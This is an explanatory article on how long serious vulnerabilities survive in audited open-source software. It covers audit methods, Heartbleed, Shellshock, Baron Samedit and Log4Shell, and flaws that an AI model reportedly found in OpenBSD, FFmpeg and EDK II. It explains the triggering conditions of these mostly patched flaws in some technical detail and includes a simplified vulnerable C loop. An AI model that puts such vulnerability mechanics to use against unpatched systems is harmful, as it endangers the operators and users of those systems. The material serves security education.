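# How long critical bugs survive in heavily audited open-source code, and how many remain

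## What is a latent vulnerability, and what does an audit check?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Much of the internet runs on it, including web servers, browsers and the encryption behind online payments. Many people look for mistakes in the most widely used projects, but several serious ones have gone unreported for years. The best known is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that came to light in 2014. A latent vulnerability is a security flaw in released code that nobody has publicly reported. The number that remain matters to everyone who depends on this software, and the question became more pressing in 2026, when AI systems searched much of the same code at scale.

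### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its authors did not intend. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow. The two lines of C below copy a message that has arrived over a network, and they contain a vulnerability. They simplify an example in MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public list of common software weaknesses.

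```c
for (i = 0; i < msg->length; i++)
    copy[i] = msg->body[i];
```

The sender supplies both the body of the message and the number in `length`, and the program never compares the two. If someone sends four bytes but states a length of 4,000, the loop reads 3,996 bytes of whatever lies past the end of the message in memory. If the program then sends the copy back, the sender receives those bytes too, and they may include passwords or encryption keys. Heartbleed was a bug of this type. If the copy has room for fewer than 4,000 bytes, the loop also overwrites neighbouring memory, which can be worse because an attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes take over the program. The fix is to reject, before the loop runs, any message whose stated length exceeds what arrived or what the copy can hold. Programmers call errors like these memory-safety bugs, and they are common in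 C and C++ because those languages leave such checks to the programmer.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain something. Here it would be the deceptive message and whatever the attacker uses to extract the keys from the reply.

Whether a missing check counts as a vulnerability depends on who controls the input, and auditors and maintainers can disagree about whether a particular case qualifies. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab examined the source code of PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a number could overflow when PHP read a badly written configuration file. The auditors listed this as a low-severity security issue. PHP's maintainers classed it as an ordinary bug, reasoning that an attacker would already need control of the configuration.

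The usual unit for counting vulnerabilities is the CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The catalogue's operators authorise other organisations, many of them makers of the affected software, to assign the identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations should not count a condition without any security impact, and they should consider whether two flaws could be fixed independently before counting them separately. The rules leave a good deal to judgment. Quarkslab reported 17 issues with some security severity in PHP, which resulted in four CVEs. The catalogue covers only publicly disclosed flaws, so a count of its published entries excludes latent vulnerabilities.

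### From the faulty change to the last patched machine

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the life of a vulnerability as a sequence of five events. First, a programmer makes the change that introduces it. Then someone finds it, and from then on the risk depends partly on that person's intentions. Next, someone discloses it publicly, and the developers publish a fix in the source code. Finally, the last affected machine receives the patch, which may happen long afterwards or never.

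A vulnerability's lifetime is the time between the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it. It excludes the wait until people update their machines. Developers record each change as a dated commit, so a researcher can in principle find both dates in the project's history. When several commits contributed to the flaw or its fix, Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first commit that contributed to the flaw to the last one that contributed to the fix.

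That choice matters when a vulnerability has several origins or disappears for a time. A single CVE for the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers covers missing checks that five different commits introduced over eight years, and its lifetime is counted from the oldest commit. In another kernel case, a programmer introduced a flaw in 2015, and about a year later someone removed it during a code cleanup without recognising it as a security problem. New work reintroduced the flaw six months after that, and the final fix came within a month. The researchers count the whole period because a user on a "stable" version, which receives only critical patches, would probably never have received the accidental repair.

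The five events need not come in order, and some never happen. A researcher who reports a flaw privately lets the developers publish the fix and the disclosure together, and some vendors patch without telling anyone. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a messier case. A core developer saw the first signs of a memory-corruption flaw in 2024. Colleagues thought someone might exploit it but found no concrete way to do so, and they could not agree on a fix that would neither break other software nor create new problems. Work stalled and restarted for months. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that the same root cause allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on the server over the network. The project released the fix on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation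 Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had made their first attempts on October 17, and many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

The discovery of that flaw could reasonably be dated to either 2024 or August 2026. By the definition above, it was latent throughout, although the people responsible for the code knew something was wrong. Commit dates are less ambiguous, which is one reason to measure lifetimes from them.

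### What "heavily audited" can mean

Several quite different activities go under the name of auditing, and they cover very different amounts of code.

The most routine check is the review of each change. Before a commit enters the main version of a project, other developers may read it, discuss it and test it. Over the years this can cover nearly every line, but reviewers read each line when it is new and look mostly at what has changed. They therefore have no reason to review code again if nobody edits it.

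Static analysis is the automated inspection of code without running it. The tool models how data moves through the program and looks for paths from a "source", where outside input enters, to a "sink", where that input could do harm. In the loop above, the source is the network message and the sink is the copy. The tool can check an entire codebase in one run. What it detects depends on the patterns its makers have described, and a person still has to sort the real problems from the false alarms. MITRE rates the method's effectiveness against mismatched lengths as high but adds that it finds only some instances.

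Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the code on very many generated inputs while watching for crashes or other signs of error. A programmer first writes a harness, a small program that feeds each input to one part of the software. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a widely used fuzzer, describes the coverage-guided form. The fuzzer starts with a collection of sample inputs, alters them at random, and records which parts of the code each input reaches. If an altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and alters it in turn.

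The manual's toy example shows why this works much better than blind guessing. A function crashes only when its input begins with the characters "HI!". Three random bytes match that about once in 16.8 million tries. But the function checks the characters one at a time, so an input that begins with just "H" reaches a new line of code. The fuzzer keeps that input and next needs to find only the "I". In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer made its first gain in coverage at the 144th input and its fourth at the 1,696th, then triggered the crash.

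Memory errors often don't crash the program, so the faulty loop could read thousands of stray bytes without anyone noticing. Developers therefore combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, a tool built into a test version of the program that reports memory errors as they occur. The sanitizer stops the run at the stray read, and the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. This method still misses errors in code that the harness never calls, or that runs only under settings the harness does not use.

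A paid audit brings in outside specialists for a fixed period, and they usually combine these methods with their own reading of the code. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which organises such audits, stresses that each one needs a scope suited to the project (OSTIF, 2025). In 2022, for example, the security firm Trail of Bits audited curl, a tool and library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet (López, Michaels and Płatek, 2022, *cURL Security Assessment*). Four consultants worked on it between September 12 and October 7, for a total of five and a half engineer-weeks, and six more people contributed another five days. They ran static analysers and followed up the promising leads by hand. They also read eleven components, including the code that handles cookies, web addresses, redirects and logins.

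The auditors said they did not have time to review all the protocols that curl supports. They also did not check whether curl works correctly with the encryption libraries it can use, and they assessed the fuzzing in only one common configuration. López and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a complete list of curl's flaws.

OSS-Fuzz, a Google-backed service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, was already running on curl, but the auditors found that it had missed most of the code for two web headers. A server can use these headers to redirect a client to another service or to require encryption. Curl accepts them only over an encrypted connection, which the fuzzing harness did not use. The auditors changed the test version of curl so that the fuzzer could reach this code, and they wrote new harnesses for other neglected parts. Through this work they found one of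 the audit's two high-severity flaws, in which curl released the same piece of memory twice.

Coverage can also shrink after an audit. When Trail of Bits reviewed curl again, it found that the project's OSS-Fuzz coverage had "silently dropped significantly" (*cURL HTTP3*, 2023). curl's maintainers list three outside audits between 2016 and 2024, and the last covered only the components for HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol.

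A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports. Hunters set their own hours and, within the programme's rules, look wherever they expect to find something. They may search intensely, but it is hard to know what they have covered because a hunter who reads a file for a week and finds nothing usually files no report. Someone on the project must also check every report that comes in, whether or not it earns a payment. The PHP Foundation counted 15 published CVEs between July 1 and mid-October 2026, compared with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

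### Linus's law

Open-source developers were arguing for their way of working well before most projects could hope for a paid audit. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, first presented in 1997, the programmer Eric S. Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel. In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be characterised quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone.

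Torvalds objected to an earlier wording, pointing out that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted the correction but maintained that both steps tend to happen quickly.

Raymond's argument depends more on the variety of people than on their number. Each additional person uses the program differently and brings different tools and habits of thought, so a bug that looks deep to one developer may be shallow to another. This still requires many people who actually run or read the code. Raymond had in mind "a thousand eager co-developers pounding on every single new release". He also assumed that they select themselves, so contributors tend to be capable, and that they can search in parallel without much coordination.

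Raymond also assumed, without saying so, that the people looking would be able to see the problem. His evidence was the reliability of Linux, which ran for months or years without a failure. Users notice crashes, but they are much less likely to notice a missing length check, because ordinary software gives the true length of its messages and the loop then works correctly.

### Old, popular, open and examined code

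Age and popularity do not show that anyone has checked a piece of software, though people who trust software for those reasons are usually inferring that someone has. PHP is both old and popular. Rasmus Lerdorf released it in 1995, but an old project contains plenty of new lines. According to Loayza Meneses and colleagues, 76.2 percent of the websites whose programming language could be determined were using PHP. Heavy use tests what ordinary visitors do, but it does not supply reviewers. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a member of the security team describes PHP's core maintainers as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

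PHP is also open source, so anyone may read its code, but no one is obliged to. A claim that code has been examined therefore needs to include who examined it, which part and version they looked at, and what method they used. Quarkslab's audit lasted 57 days and was limited to one tagged version of PHP. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget did not cover the whole codebase, so the auditors concentrated on the components that they and the maintainers considered most critical, including the database driver, file upload handling and the cryptographic functions.

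The flaw that the project fixed in October 2026 was in PHP's memory management, which nearly every request uses but which was not on the audit's list of components. The auditors had also built their model of likely attacks around PHP-FPM, one way of connecting PHP to a web server. The attack that worked with default settings went through a different one, the PHP module for the Apache server. The developer who noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 was fixing a different problem that Quarkslab had reported in the audit.

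## How did Heartbleed, Shellshock, Baron Samedit and Log4Shell go unnoticed for years?

PHP's developers had an early sign of the flaw they fixed in October 2026. In four older and better-known cases, the maintainers seem to have had no such warning or to have missed it. Those flaws were in released code for two to 25 years. The projects and the people who found the flaws have since published enough to reconstruct most of what went wrong.

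### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections between computers using TLS, the protocol that protects web addresses beginning with "https". A heartbeat is a small message that one side of a TLS connection sends to check that the other side is still there. It carries a few bytes of data, called the payload, which the other side sends back. OpenSSL added support for heartbeats in version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, according to Security Boulevard's *SSL/TLS heartbeat read overrun aka 64kb memory leak (CVE-2014-0160)*.

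The flaw was in the code that wrote the reply, and it was the same mistake as in the earlier C example. According to *Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) vulnerability overview* (2014), a heartbeat request contains a payload and a separate number for the payload's size. OpenSSL used that number without checking it when copying the payload into the reply, so if the number was too large, the reply also included neighbouring memory. The number occupies two bytes, so it can't exceed 65,535. This matches the 64k limit in the project's advisory, in which OpenSSL (2014) attributed the leak to "a missing bounds check". A malicious server could also use the flaw to read the memory of a client that connected to it.

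An OpenSSL developer reviewed the heartbeat code before accepting it, but neither he nor its author noticed that it failed to compare a request's stated size with its actual size. Ordinary use after the release didn't reveal the bug. Requests with a false size left no trace in the logs, so an administrator couldn't have learned from them that a server had leaked its keys.

OpenSSL credited the discovery to Neel Mehta of Google's security team, who later said he had been going through the TLS code line by line. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish maker of security-testing tools, independently found the same flaw at about the same time while working on one of their products. Two discoveries so close together, after two years without any, may be a coincidence, or they may mean that hardly anyone had looked closely before. The second explanation would fit with later tests in which a fuzzer found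 the flaw without much trouble.

OpenSSL published its Heartbleed advisory on April 7, 2014. Only the 1.0.1 releases and a beta of 1.0.2 had the flaw, because older versions didn't support heartbeats. Two days later NCSC (2014), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that anyone on the internet could read the memory of an affected system. The exposed data might include secret keys, names and passwords, and code for exploiting the flaw was already public. OpenSSL told users who couldn't upgrade immediately to rebuild the library without heartbeats, which most websites probably didn't need.

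### Shellshock

Bash is the standard shell, a program that reads and runs commands, on most Linux systems. When one program starts another, it can pass along settings called environment variables, which are text in the form name=value. Bash users can group commands into a named function, and a little-known feature lets bash pass these functions to a new copy of itself. Because the environment holds only text, bash stores the function's source code as the value of a variable, and the new copy turns it back into a function when it starts.

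In *Shellshock timeline* (2014), Stéphane Chazelas, who found the flaw, traced this feature to August 1989 and bash 1.03, using an old change log and Usenet discussions from the period. He described the code as very simple. It replaced the equals sign with a space and interpreted the result. For a function called `greet`, the first line below is what the environment contained and the second is what bash interpreted.

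```
greet=() { echo hello; }
greet () { echo hello; }
```

The conversion worked because the second line is what a user would type to define the function. Bash interpreted the whole line as it would any other input, and nothing in the code checked that the text ended where the definition ended. Defining a function doesn't run it, but a command placed after the closing brace would run as the new shell started.

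In 1989 this may not have looked like a security problem. The person who set the variables was usually the person running the shell, and someone who can already run commands gains nothing by hiding one in a variable. Later, web servers began to pass parts of a visitor's request to other programs as environment variables. If one of those programs started bash, text from a stranger reached the import code. In his report to the maintainer, Chazelas named web headers and the SSH remote login service as two routes for an attack. The flaw's age is partly a matter of definition, because it is 25 years counting from the original commit, but the web didn't exist for the first few of those.

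The design was public from the beginning, but few people knew of the feature. Bash's developers expected no hostile input, so they had not written the parser, the part that interprets commands, to withstand it. Someone searching bash for security flaws had little reason to start with the parser.

In *Stéphane Chazelas* (2014), a mailing-list reply about how he found Shellshock, Chazelas wrote that he had neither read bash's code nor seen an attack. In July 2014 he had discovered a different problem in the GNU C library, which also involved environment variables. Under narrow conditions it let a user get around a restriction on what they could run over SSH, and one of bash's design choices made it worse. With that in mind, he thought about how bash imports functions from environment variables. He knew part of the mechanism and guessed that bash implemented the rest in the simplest possible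 way, which would be "a big security hole". He had no reason to think that anyone had exploited it before, though he couldn't rule it out.

Chazelas worked this out on the morning of September 12, 2014 and reported it that afternoon. Going by times he gave elsewhere, bash's maintainer, Chet Ramey, had a first patch a little over five hours later. It made bash stop at the end of the function definition, but bash still fed text from the environment to its parser. The public learned of the flaw on September 24. Later that day Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, published an error in the parser that might allow another exploit, and researchers soon found four more. A later, more general patch made bash import functions only from variables whose names carry a special prefix, so a variable holding a web header would never reach the parser. By then the original flaw and its successors accounted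 for six CVEs.

### Baron Samedit

Sudo lets a user run a command with another account's privileges, usually those of root, which controls a whole Linux or Unix machine. Because sudo decides who may do this, a bug in it can give root access to users who shouldn't have it. *Baron Samedit* (Qualys, 2021), the advisory from the security firm that found the flaw, traces it to a July 2011 commit. The first release with the flaw followed that August, according to *A major vulnerability in Sudo* (Edge, 2021).

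The error concerns backslashes. Sudo can pass a command to a shell, where characters such as semicolons and quotation marks have special meanings. It first "escapes" these characters, putting a backslash before each one so that the shell treats it as plain text. Another part of the program later removes the backslashes, because sudo needs the original text to compare with the rules on who may run what and to write in a log.

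This unescaping code measures the text, reserves that much memory, and copies the characters one by one. When it reaches a backslash, it normally skips the backslash and copies the next character, whatever that is. In C, a zero byte marks the end of text. If the text ends with a single backslash, the next character is that zero byte, so the loop copies it and keeps reading past the end of the text until it reaches another zero byte. It writes everything it reads into the reserved memory, which is too small to hold it.

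Normally this couldn't happen. A backslash is itself a special character, so the escaping code doubles each one, and escaped text never ends with a single backslash that the loop could trip over. The unescaping code was safe as long as the escaping code had always run first. But the two pieces of code used slightly different conditions:

| Step | Sudo's mode | Shell option |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | run | on |
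| Unescape | run, edit or check | on |

In edit or check mode with the shell option on, sudo would remove backslashes that it had never added. Selecting either mode in the usual way made sudo reject the shell option, so the bug at first seemed impossible to trigger. Then Qualys's researchers noticed that sudo can also be run as `sudoedit`, the name people use for editing files. Running it under that name turned on edit mode but didn't change the list of permitted options, so sudo still accepted the shell option.

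The Sudo project's own explanation, *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping*, describes two bugs. The overrun would have been harmless without the mistake in handling the options, and fixing either bug prevents the attack.

Sudo was an obvious program to check, and a different vulnerability in it had been disclosed only a year before. Edge thought that inspection or fuzzing might well have caught Baron Samedit earlier, and he took its long survival as a sign of "a certain amount of complacency" among open-source developers. That criticism is fair for the copying loop, because running past the end of a string is one of the most common errors in C. But a reviewer who spotted the error would next have looked at the escaping code and could reasonably have concluded, as Qualys nearly did, that the dangerous input never reaches the loop. A fuzzer that started the program only under the name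 `sudo` would never have triggered the overrun. Edge also cited the security journalist Hanno Böck's remark that sudo is probably far more complex than such a tool should be.

Baron Samedit allowed local privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access to a machine gains full control of it, so a remote attacker first had to get in some other way. The attacker needed neither a password nor permission to use sudo, and the flaw was exploitable in the default configuration. Qualys obtained root on then-current versions of Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora. Qualys' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021) calls sudo "near-ubiquitous" and relays unverified reports that macOS, AIX and Solaris were also vulnerable. GCVE's *CVE-2021-3156* (2021), a record in a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attackers have actively exploited the flaw.

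### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. It supports lookups, which are placeholders that Log4j replaces with values such as the current date.

In July 2013 a user named Woonsan Ko asked for another kind of lookup so that he could send each web application's logs to a separate file. In his request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, he wrote that it would be "really convenient" if the configuration could find the right destination through JNDI, Java's standard interface for looking up resources by name. He attached the code. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that the Log4j team reviewed the change and committed it on July 18, a day after the date on the request.

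Ko had asked for lookups in the configuration, which a program's operator writes. But Log4j also replaced placeholders in log messages, which often contain text from strangers, such as the username in a failed login. If a stranger put a JNDI placeholder in that text, Log4j would pass it to JNDI, which could load and run code from a server the stranger chose. This allowed remote code execution on any affected program that logged the text.

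Every component in that chain did what its designers intended. An explainer by the Apache Software Foundation attributes the vulnerability to a combination of deliberate features in Log4j, JNDI and LDAP, a protocol for querying directories. *The Bike Shed*, a column in the magazine ACM Queue, points out that Heartbleed was a mistake, whereas someone had added the Log4j feature on purpose and it worked as planned. The columnist criticises the review board for never examining that design decision or why nobody reconsidered it.

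The Log4j team had a chance to reconsider lookups when a user, Löser, complained that the library was altering the text he asked it to log. It had mistaken a string from another library, Apache Camel, for a date placeholder and reported an error. In *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, Löser objected that nobody could know which strings Log4j would interpret. He asked for a switch to turn lookups off, and said they should probably be off by default. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source conference, date the complaint to November 2014 and note that the team considered the behaviour a feature. The project marked the request as resolved in version 2.7, but Log4j went on interpreting messages by default until the fix for Log4Shell in 2021. Löser was worried about compatibility rather than attacks, but far fewer programs would have been exposed if the team had turned lookups off by default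 as he suggested.

Security researchers gave a more specific warning five years before the Log4j vulnerability was discovered. In the 2016 Black Hat talk *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land*, they described a type of attack they knew from malware and said it would also work against web applications that run JNDI lookups on names an attacker controls. According to the Apache Software Foundation, they even advised against doing exactly what Log4j was doing, but the advice never reached Log4j's maintainers. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed related research from 2015, 2017 and 2019.

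Sources disagree about whether more scrutiny would have caught Log4Shell. David Nalley, president of the Apache Software Foundation, told the US Senate that no automated tool on the market would have caught the flaw, and that it had survived seven years of contributors going over the code (SC Media, *Apache head*). Log4j's developers told the review board much the same about automated testing, but thought an extensive audit might have found it. The board concluded that a focused review in 2013 could have found it if the reviewer understood the security implications of JNDI, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Team member Christian Grobmeier, interviewed in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, rejected the idea that this was a simple flaw that better funding would have caught.

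These positions differ less than they seem to. A general code review could easily have missed the lookup, because no single line was faulty. Money would have helped if it had paid for someone who knew about JNDI attacks, and such people were easier to find after 2016 than in 2013. The foundation's explainer, written in the aftermath, also suggested that an AI able to find such architectural problems was probably a decade or more away, but AI systems were searching open-source code at scale within five years.

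The project's advisory, archived by Openwall (2021), credits Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team with finding Log4Shell, and the Apache Software Foundation says the flaw was found by visual inspection of the code. Apache received the report on November 24, 2021. Its developers worked on the fix in public, and on December 9 a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat. The foundation released the corrected version the next day. One of the developers' records for that change, in the foundation's issue tracker, notes that searches of GitHub and Stack Overflow had found nobody who used lookups in messages.

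Researchers reported four more vulnerabilities in Log4j before the end of December. Some resulted directly from the rush, since the foundation acknowledged that its early fixes were incomplete. One of the four affected the older version 1.2.

Log4Shell received the highest possible severity score, and it affected many systems because developers reuse libraries. By December 14, almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j, and many organisations did not know which of their systems contained it. One US federal department told the review board it had spent 33,000 hours responding. The board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

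### Two memory errors and two unsafe features

The ages below run from the commit that introduced each flaw to its public disclosure, except for Heartbleed's, which starts at the first release that contained the flaw. The first fix for each came within a few days of disclosure, so counting to the fix instead would make almost no difference.

| Flaw | Introduced | Disclosed | Age in years | Type | How people found it |
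|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | March 2012 | April 7, 2014 | 2.1 | Memory error: reads too far | Reading the code; separately, work on a testing tool |
| Shellshock | August 1989 | September 24, 2014 | 25.1 | Unsafe feature | Reasoning about how the feature must work |
| Baron Samedit | July 2011 | January 26, 2021 | 9.5 | Memory error: writes too far | Analysing the conditions in the code |
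| Log4Shell | July 18, 2013 | December 9, 2021 | 8.4 | Unsafe feature | Reading the code |

Heartbleed and Baron Samedit are memory errors. In both, the program accesses memory it should not, and a sanitizer can report this if a test triggers it. Shellshock and Log4Shell involve no comparable invalid operation for a sanitizer to report, since bash is meant to run commands and Log4j's users had asked for JNDI lookups. To recognise either as a vulnerability, someone has to ask who might supply the text and whether that person should have so much power over the program. The Log4j team has since recorded its answer in an explicit threat model, which states who is responsible for which aspects of security. Apache Software Foundation's *Lessons from Log4Shell* lists this model among the improvements since 2021.

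The flaws varied in how hard they were to spot. Heartbleed was one missing comparison, visible to anyone who read the function and asked where the number came from. Shellshock was even easier to spot, since Chazelas worked it out without opening the source code. Baron Samedit took more effort, because a reader had to connect the copying loop, the escaping code and a quirk of the program's second name. Log4Shell required knowledge of a separate Java component as well as of Log4j. Yet Shellshock lasted longest by a wide margin, so a long life doesn't show that a flaw was well hidden. Shellshock more likely survived because few people with security in mind ever considered the bash feature involved.

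Bash's parser had been public for decades, and researchers found five more flaws in it soon after Shellshock gave them a reason to look. The Apache Software Foundation observes that this often happens once an issue becomes public. Few vulnerabilities were known in such code because it had received little attention, so the low count was little evidence of how many existed.

The ages of these four flaws don't show how long a typical vulnerability lasts. The flaws are famous because they affected many machines and had memorable names, and a bug that hid for 25 years gets more attention than one fixed in a month. Their average age is 11.3 years, but it falls to 6.7 without Shellshock. Thousands of other vulnerabilities from the same period received only a CVE number. Any estimate of how long flaws usually last has to include them, which is why Alexopoulos and colleagues measured lifetimes across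 large numbers of ordinary CVEs.

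## Why do reviewers and testing tools miss flaws in code they have checked?

Shellshock probably survived so long because of neglect. Other old flaws are harder to explain, because developers had revised the surrounding code, outside specialists had read it, and fuzzers had run it on millions of inputs. Such flaws usually survive for more than one reason, but one reason stands out in each case below.

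### Conditions that random inputs almost never meet

Suppose a program reaches a faulty line only when a four-byte number in its input equals one particular value. Four bytes can hold 2^32, or about 4.29 billion, different values, so a tool that tries random inputs at 1,000 tests a second would take 49.7 days on average to find a match. There is a 37 percent chance that it would find none in that time, and it would need about 149 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

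Coverage feedback can greatly shorten the wait if the program makes the comparison in stages, as in the "HI!" example from the libFuzzer manual. The table gives average times at 1,000 tests a second, assuming that the fuzzer changes only the bytes being compared.

| What the input must match | Random inputs | With coverage feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Four bytes, checked one at a time | 49.7 days | About 1 second |
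| Four bytes, checked together | 49.7 days | 49.7 days |
| Two four-byte numbers, checked one after the other | 585 million years | 99 days |

Coverage feedback doesn't help a fuzzer when the program checks all four bytes together, because an input with three correct bytes runs the same code as an input with none. Some fuzzers get around this by recording the values that a program compares and copying them into new inputs. This works well for a fixed number but less well for a condition that depends on how several numbers are related. Someone who reads the source code can see the required value in the comparison and confirm what happens next with a single test.

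### One number that passes two contradictory tests

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw from 1998 in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it in one of about a thousand runs.

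TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. Originally the receiver could only acknowledge everything up to a certain byte, so after a single loss the sender might resend a lot of data that had already arrived. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension proposed in 1996, lets the receiver acknowledge later ranges as well. The sender keeps a list of "holes", which are ranges it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14.

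When OpenBSD received a newly acknowledged range, it checked that the end of the range lay within the data it was currently sending, but it did not check the start. It then went through its list of holes and shrank or deleted any that the range covered. If the range started beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, OpenBSD added a hole to the end of the list for the new gap before the range. The missing check was usually harmless on its own, because acknowledging bytes -5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

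The crash happened when OpenBSD deleted the only hole in the list and then tried to add a new one for the same range. The deletion left the list empty, with no last entry to attach the new hole to. The code tried to attach it anyway, wrote to an invalid address and crashed the machine. In the example, the range would have to start at or before byte 11 to cover the hole, and also after byte 20 to require a new one. Anyone reading the code would naturally assume that no number could meet both conditions.

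The way OpenBSD compared byte numbers made it possible. The numbers have 32 bits and start again from zero when they run out, so a larger number doesn't always belong to a later byte. To decide whether byte *a* came before byte *b*, OpenBSD calculated *a* − *b* and treated the result as a signed 32-bit number, where a negative result meant yes. This is correct if the two are less than 2^31, or about 2.15 billion, apart, as they always are in genuine traffic. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, however, and a larger result wraps round and becomes negative. Since nothing checked the start of the range, an attacker could place it far enough away to cause this. A start of 2,147,483,663 would work in the example:

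| Comparison | Subtraction | Result as a signed 32-bit number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the start before byte 11? | 2,147,483,663 − 11 | −2,147,483,644 | Yes |
| Is byte 20 before the start? | 20 − 2,147,483,663 | −2,147,483,643 | Yes |

Only ten of the 4.29 billion possible starts pass both comparisons here. The number grows with the distance between the hole and the highest acknowledged byte, so on a busy connection it might be 10,000, or one in 430,000. If a tester also chose the end of the range at random, it would have to fall within a similarly narrow span. The odds would then be about one in 184 billion, which would take nearly six years at 1,000 tests a second. A fuzzer that kept a connection open with exactly one hole, left the end valid and varied only the start would need about seven minutes, but someone would have had to set it up that way. Coverage feedback would have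 helped little, because ordinary traffic already runs both the code that deletes holes and the code that adds them, so moving the start further away runs no new code until the crash.

Check Point Research had already studied this list, and reported in 2019 that an attacker could make it so long that adding to it used up the processor's time. OpenBSD responded by limiting the list to 128 holes, but the missing check remained for another seven years. The researchers were investigating how long the list could grow, which gave them little reason to consider what happens when it becomes empty.

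In a typical run, Carlini and colleagues write, Mythos Preview reads the code, guesses where a vulnerability might be, and runs the program to confirm or reject the guess. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by InfoQ (2026), contrasts this with static analysers, whose results take a lot of work to sort, and with fuzzers, whose crashes come without context and can stay unresolved for months. An AI agent can follow an input through the code and explain how it causes harm.

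### A harmless bug that a later change made dangerous

Many video services use the FFmpeg library to decode files. Carlini and colleagues call it one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, and researchers have written papers about fuzzing libraries like it. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format.

H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups them into slices. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table that records which slice each position belongs to. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with a marker that means "no slice here yet".

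Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535, and the marker is 65,535. The code doesn't cap the 32-bit counter that numbers the slices, so it can reach the same value. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one (counting from zero) is number 65,535. When the decoder looks beside a block in that slice and finds the marker in the padding around the picture, the two numbers match. The decoder then treats a block that doesn't exist as a real neighbour and writes outside the memory it should use.

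The marker dates from the 2003 commit that introduced the H.264 decoder. According to Carlini and colleagues, the clash became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers restructured the code, so they give its age as 16 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues, who count from the first commit that contributed to a flaw, would probably give it as 23. The vulnerability is fairly minor, since an attacker can write only a few bytes out of bounds and would have difficulty turning that into a working exploit.

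A reviewer who noticed the clash in 2003 would have correctly judged it harmless. To catch the flaw in 2010, a reviewer would have had to connect the new code with a seven-year-old marker and imagine a frame that no camera or editing program would produce. Compilers can warn when a program stores a 32-bit number in 16 bits, but old C code triggers so many of these warnings that developers often leave them off.

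Fuzzers were unlikely to produce such a frame either. Each extra slice runs the same code as the last, so adding more soon stops registering as new coverage. American fuzzy lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer, records roughly how many times an input runs each step, but it treats all counts of 128 or more as the same. Fuzzers also favour small inputs because they run faster, and this frame would be large. Even with one macroblock in each slice, 65,536 slices would fill a picture of 16.8 million pixels, about twice as many as a 4K television shows.

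Linux had a similar case. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes a developer who had reserved 112 bytes for saved replies in a network file system. That was enough for the largest type of reply in use at the time, but the code later had to save replies about file locks too.

### Attention in the wrong part of EDK II

Firmware is the first software to run when a computer is switched on. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes EDK II as the open-source project that "underpins most server firmware". One EDK II driver lets a machine load its operating system over a network, which is common in data centres. In October 2026 the project disclosed a flaw in that driver, CVE-2026-97631. An attacker who could reach a machine while it booted this way could run code on it before the operating system and its usual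 defences started.

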